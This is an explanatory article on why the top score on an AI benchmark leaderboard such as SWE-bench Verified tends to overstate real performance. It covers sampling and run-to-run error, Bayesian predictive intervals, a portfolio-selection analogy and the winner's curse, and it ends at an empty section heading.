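# Choosing the top-scoring model on a benchmark and predicting its performance in use

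## What a benchmark score estimates, and the argument to be tested

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Developers and researchers use benchmarks to compare language models, and they usually publish the results as a leaderboard, a table sorted by score. Some readers use leaderboards to choose a product. For example, a company that wants a model to fix bugs in its software may pick the top model on a leaderboard for software tasks and expect roughly the same success rate on its own bugs.

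SWE-bench Verified is a leaderboard of this kind. It has 500 tasks from 12 repositories on GitHub, where programmers keep and discuss their code. In each task the model has to fix a reported fault, and automated tests decide whether the fix works. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, analysed a copy of the leaderboard from 27 February 2026. Two of its 173 entries tied for first place with 79.2% (396 of 500 tasks). Each entry is a language model plus a scaffold, the program that gives the model tools and manages its steps. Both leaders ran Claude 4.5 Opus, but in different scaffolds. From here on, "model" means the whole entry.

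The snapshot is a poor guide to which model is best today. OpenAI published the benchmark in 2024, but four days before the snapshot, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) called it "increasingly contaminated", meaning that tasks or their solutions have got into models' training data. The arithmetic of the example still holds. Should the company in the example expect 79.2%?

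### Three quantities behind one number

That depends on what the 79.2% refers to. The benchmark score is a model's average result on the benchmark's tasks. The true benchmark score, which nobody can observe, is the average the model would get over all tasks of the kind the benchmark samples. Those tasks are all the faults of this sort that somebody could have collected, and the benchmark includes 500 of them. Performance in use is the model's average result on the work the company gives it after choosing it.

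*New Report*, a February 2026 notice from NIST, the American standards institute, distinguishes the first two as "benchmark accuracy" and "generalized accuracy", and points out that evaluators often report a single figure without making clear which they mean. The distinction matters because two models can differ significantly on the fixed set of questions while the same data don't show which would do better on new ones.

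Sometimes the fixed set is what matters. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a driving theory test whose questions are public, where a learner only needs to be able to answer those questions. But programmers fixed the faults in SWE-bench Verified long ago, and nobody will pay to have them fixed again, so the company cares about the benchmark score only as evidence about the other two quantities.

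Predicting performance in use from the true benchmark score is a separate step, which statistics alone cannot justify. The company's code may be older or messier than the code in 12 well-known repositories, and its engineers may reject a fix that passes every test. Xu and colleagues say that whether their results bear on deployment depends on how representative the benchmark is and on what its score means. Researchers at Princeton University, who tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs, refer to a growing number of field reports of a gap between benchmark and deployment results.

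### Sampling error

Begin with the gap between the first two quantities. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks of a benchmark as random draws from a very large, unseen population of tasks. With another 500 draws the same model would have got a somewhat different score. The standard error measures the typical size of this accident. For tasks that a model either passes or fails, it is

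√(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the score and n the number of tasks. For the leaders this gives √(0.792 × 0.208/500) ≈ 0.018, or about 1.8 percentage points. The usual 95% range extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, here from 75.6% to 82.8%.

So the first decimal of 79.2% carries very little information. The third entry in the snapshot scored 78.8%, a gap of two tasks in 500, or 0.4 points. A fair comparison of two models on the same tasks has to allow for their tendency to fail the same ones, which makes the standard error of the difference smaller than two separate errors would suggest. Even so, Wang finds that on many benchmarks it is about as large as the standard error of a single score, which here is nearly 2 points.

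The standard error shrinks with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many tasks. Scores on small benchmarks are therefore imprecise. With 50 tasks, a score of 79.2% would have a standard error of 5.7 points.

### Noise from run to run

A benchmark score depends on chance both in the choice of tasks and in the model, which picks its words partly at random and can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured the model's effect on SWE-bench Verified. They ran each of the twelve combinations of three models, two scaffolds and two temperatures (temperature controls how random the word choice is) ten times on all 500 tasks. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination. Setting the temperature to zero, which should in theory make a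 model deterministic, did not eliminate the variation.

It is tempting to add this noise to the 1.8 points. That would count it twice. Miller splits the variance of a score (the square of its standard error) into two parts:

variance = (spread of the tasks' pass rates + average run-to-run variance on a task)/n.

With one pass/fail attempt per task, the two parts in the bracket add up to p(1 − p), so the ordinary formula already includes both.

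One of the combinations that Bjarnason and colleagues tested was Devstral-2 in their own simple scaffold. Its runs averaged 63.5%, ranging from 61.8% to 65.0%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. The formula gives a single run at 63.5% a standard error of 2.15 points, or a variance of 4.6. Variation between runs accounts for 1.2 of that variance, about a quarter. However many runs were averaged, the standard error would not fall below about 1.85 points, because every run uses the same 500 tasks.

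That is a reduction of 14%, the same as the median Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) found on a different benchmark in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* They ran 16 models five times each on 99 recent programming problems and calculated how far unlimited repetition could narrow the error bars on a score. For the most erratic model, the reduction was 23%. Repetition had little to average out because, on about 80% of the problems, a model passed all five times or failed all five times. These figures are for one fairly low temperature, and repetition would help more at higher temperatures.

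Zhou and colleagues also describe a mistake that comes from confusing the first two quantities. An analyst with five runs on 99 problems may treat them as 495 independent results. The resulting interval is about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the 99 problems themselves.

Rerunning a benchmark is a decent way to find out which of two models is better on it, but a much weaker way to find out how either will do on something new. When Wang looked at differences between pairs of models, the noise from runs was typically larger than the noise from tasks, because much of the luck in the choice of tasks affects both models alike.

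### From a belief about a rate to a forecast

The standard error describes how scores scatter around a true value. The company wants to start from a score, draw a conclusion about the true value, and then predict its own future results. Bayesian statistics has a procedure for this, and a very small benchmark is enough to illustrate it.

Suppose a model passes 8 of 10 tasks and its true pass rate is unknown. A prior distribution expresses what one believes about that rate before seeing any results. The simplest prior treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible. Updating the prior with the data gives the posterior distribution. For pass/fail results and this flat prior, *Position* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) gives the posterior as a beta distribution, a standard curve for unknown proportions, with parameters 1 + passes and 1 + failures. Here that is Beta(9, 3), whose mean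 is 9/12, or 75%. This is a little below the observed 80% because the prior pulls the estimate towards 50%.

The central 95% of this curve runs from 48% to 94%. This range is a credible interval, which means that, given the prior and the data, the true rate lies inside it with 95% probability. People often read a confidence interval the same way, but its 95% means that if one repeated the experiment many times, 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. On benchmarks of a few hundred tasks or more, the two intervals are nearly the same. For 396 passes out of 500, the flat prior gives a credible interval of about 75.4% to 82.5%, within half a point of the range above. The usual formula for confidence intervals is less accurate on small benchmarks. In simulations with 100 tasks, Bowyer and colleagues found that its "95%" intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

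If the model is given ten more tasks, "seven or eight" is a fair guess for how many it will pass, but the number is uncertain for two reasons. The true pass rate could be anywhere in the posterior, and even at a known rate, the number of passes in ten tries varies by luck. *Posterior Inference & Prediction*, a chapter of the textbook Bayes Rules, explains both sources of uncertainty by asking how many of the next 20 works in a museum will be by younger artists.

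The posterior predictive distribution takes account of both. It averages the chance of each number of passes over all possible rates, weighting each rate by the posterior. For pass/fail data, this average has an exact formula, the beta-binomial distribution. *Week 3*, a set of Lancaster University course notes, derives it. In the example, the model has a 14.0% chance of passing five or fewer of the next ten tasks. Fixing the rate at its best estimate of 75% would give 7.8%, making this bad result look about half as likely as it is, because that calculation ignores the uncertainty about the rate.

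A prediction interval is a range that contains a future result with a stated probability. In the example, the interval from four to ten passes has a probability of 97.6%. Five to ten would have only 93.7%, and because passes are counted in whole numbers, the interval can't start between four and five.

With enough benchmark tasks, the credible interval for the true rate shrinks to almost nothing, but the prediction interval for a future result does not, because results on the future batch also vary by chance. Even if the company knew that its model's true benchmark score was exactly 79.2%, the model's results on batches of 100 such tasks would vary with a standard deviation of about 4.1 points, so a batch with 73 passes would not be unusual.

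### The argument

A posterior predictive distribution seems to be what the company needs, because it forecasts results and includes the uncertainty in the forecast. *Bayesian mean-variance analysis* (Bauder, Bodnar and colleagues, 2018) uses it for a similar problem in finance, both to choose a portfolio of assets and to put a prediction interval around the portfolio's future return. The argument for applying it to benchmarks has five premises.

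1. The highest score on a leaderboard is too high on average. Any one model's score is as it should be on average, sometimes above the true benchmark score and sometimes below. But whoever picks the top row tends to pick a model that was lucky with the tasks. The expected overstatement that results is the winner's curse, which Xu and colleagues put at 0.9 points for the two leaders at 79.2%. The premise concerns the average over many such choices, and a particular winner may have been unlucky and still have won.

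2. A Bayesian posterior removes the excess. If one combines the top score with a suitable prior, the resulting estimate is no longer too high on average, even though the score was the reason for choosing the model. The prior has to contain real information about how good the competing models tend to be. The flat prior of the ten-task example would move 79.2% only to 79.1%.

3. Future tasks are exchangeable with the benchmark's tasks. Tasks are exchangeable if their order and labels carry no information, so that any reshuffling of the results is equally probable. Imagine the 500 old tasks and 100 new ones in a single shuffled pile: knowing which pile a task came from, or which repository, would not help anyone guess whether the model passes it. Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, describe Bayesian prediction as a rule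 for learning about future events from the information at hand, and exchangeability is what entitles the company to learn about new tasks from old ones in this simple way.

4. The scores were not found by searching on those same tasks. A developer might test twenty versions of a model privately and publish only the best (hidden selection), or keep adjusting a model or its prompts in response to earlier scores on the same 500 tasks (adaptive reuse). The premise is that neither happened, so that the published table is a complete record of what people tried.

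5. Work in use resembles the benchmark. The new tasks in the third premise are of the benchmark's own kind, such as a 501st fault from the same 12 repositories. This premise concerns the company's tasks, in the company's code, judged by the company's standards. It excludes distribution shift, a difference between the tasks in the benchmark and the tasks met in use.

If all five hold, a posterior predictive interval computed from the benchmark data forecasts performance in use. The company could use the table of passes and failures to calculate a 95% interval for its chosen model's success rate on the next few hundred jobs, and expect the actual rate to fall inside it about 95 times in 100.

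## The portfolio result and what it establishes

The premise that a Bayesian posterior removes the winner's curse has a precedent in finance. Investors choose shares partly on past returns, and a share with an outstanding record has usually had some luck. Finance has a method to correct for this luck, but it corrects less than its reputation suggests.

### Choosing a portfolio from past returns

Harry Markowitz's 1952 mean-variance model reduces investing to a trade-off between expected return, which is the average gain per period, and risk, which is the variance around that average. An investor divides money among k assets, such as shares, in fractions called weights that add up to one. The expected return of the portfolio is the weighted average of the assets' expected returns. Its variance also depends on how the assets move together, since two shares that rarely fall in the same week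 make a steadier portfolio than either one alone.

At each level of risk, some portfolio has the highest expected return. Together these portfolios form the efficient frontier, a curve that starts at the portfolio with the smallest possible variance and rises from there. If R is the expected return and V the variance, the curve is

(R − R_min)² = ψ² × (V − V_min),

where R_min and V_min belong to the minimum-variance portfolio. The slope parameter ψ² measures how much extra return an investor gets for taking more risk. Cautious investors choose a point near the bottom of the curve and bolder ones go higher.

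Nobody knows the true expected returns and variances. The conventional approach estimates them from the past n weeks and uses the estimates in the formulas as if they were true. This gives the sample frontier, which on average is too high.

### Why the sample frontier is too high

Broadie (1993), in *Computing Efficient Frontiers using Estimated Parameters*, showed the problem in a simulation. He gave five securities true mean returns of between 0.6% and 2.2% a month, generated 24 months of random returns and computed the efficient frontier from them. One security with a true mean of 1.4% happened to average 4.2% over those months. The portfolio at the top end of the frontier, where only return counts, consisted entirely of that security. An investor would therefore have expected 4.2% a month from a portfolio with a true mean of 1.4%, even though another security had a true mean of 2.2%.

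A leaderboard has the same three quantities: the winner's benchmark score, its true benchmark score, and the true benchmark score of the model one should have picked.

The mechanism is usually called "error maximization". Broadie explains it with two securities that both truly return 1% a month but have estimated returns of 1.4% and 0.4%. A portfolio split equally between them has an estimated return of 0.9%, which is 0.1 points off because the errors partly cancel. An investor who picks the security with the higher estimate is 0.4 points off. The problem grows with the number of securities, since a longer list is more likely to include one whose estimate is far too high. With 48 months of data, the highest estimate was too high by an average of 0.42 points a month for 5 securities and 0.99 points for 40. Those figures already assume that the investor can halve the errors in the estimated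 means.

Kan and Smith (2007), in *The Distribution of the Sample Minimum-Variance Frontier*, derived the size of the error exactly for returns that are independent and normally distributed. The sample value of ψ² averages

(k − 1 + nψ²)/(n − k − 1).

For 40 assets with identical true means, the true ψ² is zero, because no choice among them can raise the expected return. But with 130 weeks of data, the sample value averages 39/89, or about 0.44. (It averages 0.43 if variances are estimated by dividing by n − 1, as below, rather than by n, as in Kan and Smith.) Far up the curve, this corresponds to about two thirds of a point of extra weekly return for each extra point of standard deviation, and all of that extra return is due to chance.

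Kan and Smith credit Siegel and Woodgate (2007) with pointing out that the error affects a portfolio's mean as well as its variance. On new data, the expected return of an optimised portfolio falls back towards that of the minimum-variance portfolio. In practice, the errors can cancel out the benefit of optimising. *Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection* (2026) cites a 2009 study in which the sample-based method could not consistently beat an equal split among all the assets.

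### The Bayesian forecast

Bauder and colleagues include the uncertainty about their estimates in the forecast before they choose the portfolio. They assume that the weekly returns are exchangeable and meet a symmetry condition. These assumptions imply that, given the true means and covariances, the weekly returns are independent draws from a normal distribution. The main version of the method uses the Jeffreys prior, a standard choice for analysts who don't want to add their own opinion. This prior is flat for the mean returns, so an average of 50% a week is considered as plausible as 0.5%. The method also needs more weeks than assets; otherwise there is too little data to estimate how all the assets move together.

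For any given portfolio, let m be its average return over the n past weeks and Q the sum of the squared deviations from that average. The first theorem in the paper gives a recipe for simulating next week's return:

return = m + √Q × [t₁/√(n(n − k)) + √(1 + t₁²/(n − k)) × t₂/√(n − k + 1)].

Here t₁ and t₂ are independent random draws from t-distributions, which are bell curves with heavier tails than the normal distribution. They have n − k and n − k + 1 degrees of freedom, respectively, and fewer degrees of freedom mean heavier tails. Roughly, t₁ represents the error in the estimated mean and t₂ the random variation in the coming week's return. A computer draws many pairs and calculates the return for each. Cutting off the lowest and highest 2.5% of these returns leaves a 95% prediction interval.

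The variance of this forecast is c × Q, where

c = 1/(n − k − 1) + (2n − k − 1)/(n(n − k − 1)(n − k − 2)).

The conventional estimate is Q/(n − 1). *Bayesian Quantile-Based Portfolio Selection* (Bodnar, Lindholm and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up by an overlapping group, proved that the recipe is equivalent to a single t-distribution with n − k degrees of freedom. This simplifies the expression for c to (n + 1)/(n(n − k − 2)).

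The factor c is 1.48 times the conventional factor 1/(n − 1) with 40 assets and 130 weeks, and 2.08 times with 25 assets and 52 weeks. The Bayesian forecast's standard deviation is therefore 22% larger in the first case and 44% larger in the second. The same ratio multiplies V_min and divides ψ², so the Bayesian frontier starts at a higher risk and rises less steeply. With many weeks and few assets, the ratio is close to 1 and the two frontiers nearly coincide.

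### The forecast keeps the sample mean

The recipe uses the average return m unchanged, and both random draws average zero. A portfolio's predictive mean is therefore exactly its sample mean, however the investor chose it.

With 24 months of data and five securities, the Bayesian forecast multiplies the estimated variance by 1.41. For the security that averaged 4.2% a month by luck, this raises the estimated standard deviation from 11.3% to 13.4%. The forecast is still centred on 4.2%, three times the true mean.

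This follows from the flat prior, which contains no information about what securities normally return. The widening also does not correct for selection, because the factor c depends on the number of weeks and assets but not on the weights. A portfolio chosen at random therefore gets the same factor as the one with the best record.

For the 40 assets with identical means, the true ψ² is zero, but the Bayesian method only reduces the sample ψ² from 0.43 to 0.29 on average. Kan and Smith give an unbiased estimator, which multiplies their sample value by (n − k − 1)/n and then subtracts (k − 1)/n. In the example, the multiplication reduces 0.44 to 0.30, and the subtraction reduces 0.30 to zero. The Bayesian method does almost exactly the same multiplication but leaves out the subtraction. The subtracted amount is what noise in the average returns would add to ψ² even if the investor knew all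 the variances and correlations, so it is the part of the error that corresponds to the winner's curse.

Bauder and colleagues are solving a different problem, and their method does help with it. Their investor can spread money over many assets and has a fixed aversion to risk. Because the forecast is wider, the formula for the optimal weights gives less weight to the assets with the highest averages, which lowers the chosen portfolio's expected return. (Their commentary on the share data describes higher expected returns at the same risk aversion, which does not fit their own formulas.) The journal version adds simulations with known true values. With 40 assets and 50 periods, the Bayesian estimate of the optimal portfolio's expected return was on average 12 times closer to the true value than the conventional one.

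A company choosing one model can't benefit in this way. It can't give the top model less weight, and its forecast for that model is centred on the score that led to its selection. An informative prior could move the centre, and Bauder and colleagues work out a version that uses one, but the correction then depends on what goes into the prior.

### What the share data tested

Bauder and colleagues illustrated the method on weekly returns of shares in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. They used portfolios of 5 to 40 shares and samples of 52 to 130 weeks, all ending on 8 October 2017. The Bayesian frontier was below the sample frontier every time, and the gap widened as the number of shares approached the number of weeks. Both findings follow from the formula for c. Nobody knows the true frontier for these shares, so we can't tell from the data how much of the optimism remained.

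They also drew 95% prediction intervals for portfolios of 25 shares and reported that none of them included a loss. That is hard to believe for a single week on the stock market. For such an interval to stay above zero, the predicted return has to be at least about twice its standard deviation. Broadie chose his simulated securities to resemble ordinary ones, and the best true portfolios in his results have a ratio of return to standard deviation of about 0.27 for a month, or about 0.13 for a week. Portfolios of 25 shares with short-selling (betting that a share will fall) allowed can have a higher ratio, but are very unlikely to reach the roughly fifteen times higher ratio that these intervals require.

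The uncorrected mean may be part of the explanation. Each interval is centred on the portfolio's average return over the same weeks that the method used to optimise it, and growth was almost steady in the last 52 of those weeks. In the journal version, the intervals still excluded losses even with monthly returns from a period that included the 2008 crash. Neither version reports how many later returns fell inside the intervals, so their actual coverage is unknown.

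Bodnar and colleagues did test their forecasts on later returns, for a related quantity. Value at risk is a loss that a portfolio should exceed only with a stated probability, such as 5%. They chose the portfolio with the lowest predicted value at risk, waited one period and checked whether the loss exceeded the prediction. One test used simulated returns, with 10,000 runs for each setting. The other used 221 companies that were in the S&P 500 both before 2010 and in March 2020, with 500 random selections of shares for each portfolio size and new weights every week. A good forecast would have a rate of 5% throughout this table, which gives the results for 100 past periods and the Jeffreys prior:

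| Number of assets | Simulated, Bayesian | Simulated, conventional | S&P 500, Bayesian | S&P 500, conventional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.6% | 7.9% | 7.7% | 8.7% |
| 30 | 11.0% | 16.9% | 11.4% | 16.0% |
| 50 | 16.8% | 30.0% | 16.2% | 27.0% |
| 70 | 20.0% | 39.7% | 22.3% | 40.4% |

The Bayesian forecasts were better than the conventional ones in every row but always still too optimistic, as Bodnar and colleagues acknowledge for large portfolios. (The table leaves out most runs of the 70-asset simulation because the conventional method had no solution in them.) An informative prior with settings estimated from the data did worse than the Jeffreys prior in all these cases, but better than the conventional method.

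The simulated results matter most here because the returns were normal and the true parameters stayed constant from the sample to the test, so heavy tails or a changing market can't explain the 16.8% in the row for 50 assets. For a portfolio fixed in advance, the same formula would have been too cautious, with losses exceeding the prediction only about 1% of the time. The rest of the 16.8% comes from choosing the portfolio on the same 100 periods that produced the forecast. That choice favours assets with underestimated risks as well as overestimated returns, and the study doesn't separate the two effects, so the 16.8% can't be used to estimate the size of the error on a leaderboard.

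### From assets to models

The method can be applied to benchmarks by treating models as assets and tasks as weeks. Each asset has a return for every week, and each model has a pass or fail on every task, so the data form the same kind of table. Choosing the top-scoring model means giving it a weight of one and the others a weight of zero. This choice is at the top end of the frontier, where Broadie found some of the largest overstatements. The correlations between assets correspond to the tendency of models to fail the same tasks.

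The SWE-bench Verified snapshot has 173 models and 500 tasks, so the ratio is 1.54. The predictive mean for a leader is still 79.2%, but the variance for a single task is 0.254, which is impossible because a pass/fail result can't have a variance above 0.25. The normal distribution describes weekly returns tolerably well, but it fits passes and failures badly because their variance depends entirely on the pass rate. The beta-binomial forecast avoids this problem. It also works when a leaderboard has more models than tasks, which the portfolio formula doesn't allow.

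The portfolio forecast also covers only one period, in which luck affects the return so much that an error in the mean is barely noticeable. A company wants to know its model's average over hundreds of jobs. Xu and colleagues estimate the winner's curse at 0.9 points, which is negligible next to the standard deviation of about 41 points for one task. But the standard deviation of a forecast for the average over a new batch of 500 similar tasks is about 2.6 points, and 0.9 points is about a third of that. An uncorrected mean therefore matters more in a forecast for a batch of tasks than in a forecast for next week's return.

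Exchangeability is doubtful in both settings, for different reasons. Markets change over time. Broadie tested monthly returns on five classes of American assets and found strong evidence of changing parameters in samples that went back more than 30 years. Benchmark tasks need not be ordered in time, but many come from the same few repositories. Benchmarks also have the problem of adaptive reuse, because developers can revise a model to do better on tasks already used to judge it, whereas nobody can change a share's past returns.

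## Why the highest of many scores is too high

Broadie's investor expected 4.2% a month from a security whose true mean was 1.4%. Smith and Winkler (2006) proved in *The Optimizer's Curse* that anyone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect a similar disappointment, getting less than the estimate, when the estimates are right on average. They were writing for decision analysts, who compare options such as research projects or ways to develop an oil field, and they called the effect the optimizer's curse. On a leaderboard, the same effect is the winner's curse.

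### The proof

Suppose that every score on a leaderboard is unbiased, meaning that over many draws of the tasks it would average out at the model's true benchmark score. Call the model with the highest score A and the model with the highest true score B (they may be the same model). Then

A's score − A's true score ≥ A's score − B's true score ≥ B's score − B's true score.

The left-hand inequality holds because no model has a higher true score than B, and the right-hand one holds because no model has a higher score than A. B is the same model in every draw of the tasks and its score is unbiased, so the last expression averages zero over all possible draws. The first expression therefore averages zero or more, which is premise 1. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) sets out the argument in this form.

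The middle expression also averages zero or more, so the top score is on average at least as high as the highest true score of any model on the leaderboard. It tends to overestimate even what the best available model can do.

Unbiased scores can produce a biased winner because A, unlike B, is not the same model in every draw.

The proof holds for any number of models and any pattern of errors. The average excess is zero only if a truly best model comes top in every possible draw, which won't happen on a leaderboard with close competition. The size of the excess depends on the competition, the number of tasks and how correlated the models' errors are.

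### The size of the excess for equal models

Smith and Winkler consider three options that all have a true value of zero. The estimates of those values are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so someone who picks that option should expect its true value to fall short of its estimate by 0.85 standard deviations. With ten options, the expected shortfall is 1.54 standard deviations.

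For models on a benchmark, the relevant standard deviation is the standard error of a score. But the scores aren't independent, because the models are tested on the same tasks. If the benchmark happens to contain many easy tasks, every score goes up and no model gains an advantage.

Smith and Winkler show how correlation between errors matters, using an example with two equally good options. Each option's estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount, and the chooser picks the option with the higher estimate. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, so the chosen estimate is too high 75% of the time. If the errors always agree, the chosen estimate is too high half the time and too low half the time, so it is correct on average.

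The general formula takes only a few steps. Suppose J equal models have the same true score, their scores have standard error σ, and any two scores have correlation r. If r isn't negative, each score can be written as

score = true score + σ × (√r × C + √(1 − r) × E),

where C is luck that all the models share and E is the model's own luck. C and all the Es are independent standard normal variables, with mean zero and standard deviation one. Because C is the same for every model, it has no influence on which one wins, and it averages zero. The winner is the model with the largest E. The expected excess is therefore

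σ × √(1 − r) × (expected maximum of J standard normals).

*Selection Bias Correction and Effect Size Estimation Under Dependence* (Tan, Simon and Witten, 2014) proved this formula for studies that measure thousands of genes at once and follow up the ones with the largest effects.

Take ten equal models with a true score of 78% on a benchmark of 500 tasks. The standard error is √(0.78 × 0.22/500), or 1.85 points. If the scores were independent, the excess would be 1.85 × 1.54, or about 2.9 points. With a correlation of 0.7 it is 2.9 × √0.3, or about 1.6 points. The same calculation for other numbers of models gives:

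| Equal models | Expected maximum (standard errors) | Excess if r = 0 (points) | Excess if r = 0.5 (points) | Excess if r = 0.7 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 2.3 |

The average excess of the top score over the model's true score grows slowly with the number of models, rising by less than half when the number goes from ten to fifty. The top score can also be too low. With ten equally good models whose scores have a correlation of 0.7, this happens about 17% of the time, mostly because the tasks were hard for all the models.

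The formula assumes normally distributed errors, but other distributions can't make the excess much larger. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian, 2026) derives the largest possible excess for any distribution. For ten independent scores with a standard error of 1.85 points, that limit is 3.9 points, compared with an excess of 2.9 under the normal distribution.

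### How strongly scores are correlated

If the tasks are independent draws, the correlation between two models' scores equals the correlation between their results on a single task. If two scores have equal variance and correlation r, the variance of their difference is 2(1 − r) times the variance of either score. Wang found that the variance of the difference is about equal to the variance of one score on many benchmarks, which implies a correlation of about 0.5.

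The correlation between models' results can be much higher. On *ORQA* (2026), a benchmark of professional knowledge, the stronger models' results on individual questions correlated at 0.91 to 0.94, even between models from different companies. At a correlation of 0.93, the highest score among ten equally good models would be only about 0.8 points too high.

Miller points out that models don't share run-to-run noise, so this noise limits how strongly two models' scores can correlate. It made up about a quarter of the variance of Devstral-2's score on SWE-bench Verified, so the correlation between that model's score and an equally noisy model's can't be much above 0.75.

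Viakhirev and colleagues measured how much more the top score is inflated when models are not tested on the same tasks. They tested one small language model in eight configurations, which differed in temperature, the number of worked examples in the prompt and whether the model reasoned step by step. Each configuration answered 4,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and its average served as its true score. They then drew small sets of these questions 20,000 times and picked the top scorer each time. When all eight configurations answered the same 64 questions, the top score was on average 3.1 points above the best configuration's true score. When each configuration got eight questions of its own, also 64 in total, the gap was 18.9 points. Part of the increase comes from the smaller sets, which make the standard error 2.8 times larger, and part from using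 different questions for each configuration, so that an easy or hard set no longer moves all the scores together.

### When the models are not equal

The winner's score overstates its true performance most when all the models are equally good. The upward error in the winner's score can't be larger than the largest on the leaderboard, and it is that large only if the model with the largest error wins. That model always wins when the models are equally good, but when they differ, a weak model may have the largest error and still lose.

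Smith and Winkler studied three options with evenly spaced true values, measuring the spacing in standard deviations of the estimates. The original article gave the wrong figures for the expected disappointment because of a simulation error. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) gives the right ones. Both sets of figures still circulate, and Ben-Haim's 2019 notes reproduce the old ones.

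| Step between true values | Disappointment, 2006 | Disappointment, corrected | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

The old figures match the expected top estimate minus the true value of the best option, which is the middle expression in the proof. The disappointment is larger because the chooser sometimes picks an option whose true value is lower than the best one's. At a step of one standard deviation, this adds 0.32 to the 0.22. The disappointment therefore shrinks more slowly than the original article suggested, and a lead of one standard error offers little protection against it.

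The excess is smaller when one model is clearly better than the others. Suppose one of the ten models in the earlier example has a true score of 81% instead of 78%, and the correlation is still 0.7. That model now gets the top score about nine times in ten, and the average excess falls from 1.6 points to about 0.4. If its true score is five points above the others, the excess almost disappears.

For the same reason, models far below the top hardly affect the excess. Tan and colleagues showed that, with two groups of equal options, the excess at the top comes to depend only on the upper group as the gap between the groups widens. A leaderboard with 173 entries may have only a handful of models with a realistic chance of coming first, so the number to use in the formula is closer to that handful than to 173. Xu and colleagues' estimate of 0.9 points for the SWE-bench Verified leaders is well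 below what the formula would give for 173 equal models with a correlation of 0.7.

When models are equally good, the excess falls with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many tasks. When models differ, it falls faster, because the true gaps also become larger relative to the standard error. Take three models with independent scores and true scores spaced 1.85 points apart. On 500 tasks, the standard error is also 1.85 points, and the excess is 0.54 × 1.85, or 1.0 points. On 2,000 tasks, the standard error is 0.93 points, so the spacing is two standard errors and the excess is about 0.2 points. A correlation of 0.75 between the models' scores on the original 500 tasks would have the same effect, because it multiplies the part of the error that differs between models by √(1 − 0.75), or one half.

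### The best of several runs

A developer can run one model several times on the same tasks and report the highest score. The runs are like equally good models with correlated scores, because the choice of tasks affects every run equally and the scores differ only by run-to-run noise. The excess is therefore the standard deviation between runs times the expected maximum.

Bjarnason and colleagues found a median standard deviation of 1.5 points across runs on SWE-bench Verified. With that spread, the best of ten runs would be about 2.3 points too high. For three of their combinations, the best of ten runs was 1.0, 1.5 and 2.5 points above the average, compared with 1.5, 1.7 and 2.2 from the formula.

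The effect can be much larger on a small benchmark with a noisy marking system. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports 23 runs of one configuration on the 95 tasks of LiveMCPBench, which tests how well models use software tools. A language model marks the answers, and its judgements also vary. The runs averaged 69.4%, and the best scored 76.8%, 7.4 points higher. The formula would give a gap of about 10 points, but the scores were lopsided, with the worst run 11.5 points below the average.

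The proof assumed that every score was unbiased, but the best of several runs is biased upward. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) proves that the expected maximum of several results from the same distribution is above their mean whenever the results vary. A model scored by its best run would therefore have an inflated score even with no competitors, and choosing the top scorer among several such models inflates it further. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that picking the best run after seeing the results can turn an ordinary fluctuation into a claim to the state of the art. Publishing the best of several private versions inflates a score in the same way. Averaging all the runs avoids the bias that comes from picking the best one.

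### Three neighbouring ideas

Regression to the mean is the tendency of extreme measurements to be followed by less extreme ones. It affects the bottom of a leaderboard as well as the top. In the example of ten equal models with a correlation of 0.7, the lowest score is on average 1.6 points too low. Regression to the mean can also occur without any selection. If a developer's models usually score about 70% and a new one scores 79%, a sensible forecast for its next test is somewhat below 79%. That forecast depends on what such models usually score, whereas the proof of the winner's curse takes the true scores as fixed and uses no group average.

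The name "winner's curse" comes from auctions. When oil companies bid for the same tract of land, each has an expert's estimate of its value, and the company with the highest estimate tends to win. Thaler (1988) distinguishes two versions of the curse: the winner pays more than the tract is worth, or the tract is worth less than the winner's expert estimated. Only the second, milder version applies to a leaderboard. Bidders estimate the value of one object and each sees only its own estimate, whereas a company choosing a model sees the scores of many different models. A bidder who understands the curse can bid less, but the company isn't bidding against anyone, so it can only lower its expectations.

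An inflated score doesn't mean the company chose the wrong model. When ten models are equally good, no choice can be wrong, but the winner's score is still 1.6 points too high. The blog post *The optimizer's curse* makes the same point about decisions in general, that a decision can be good even if the estimate of its value is too optimistic.

In the experiment with 64 shared questions, the chosen configuration was on average only 0.44 points worse than the best one. Its score was 3.09 points above the best configuration's true score, so it overstated its own true score by about 3.5 points. (Viakhirev and colleagues describe the 3.09 points as the overstatement of the winner's own accuracy, but they define it relative to the best configuration.) The winning score's error as a forecast was therefore about eight times the accuracy lost by choosing the top-ranked configuration.

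## Shrinking the top score with a prior

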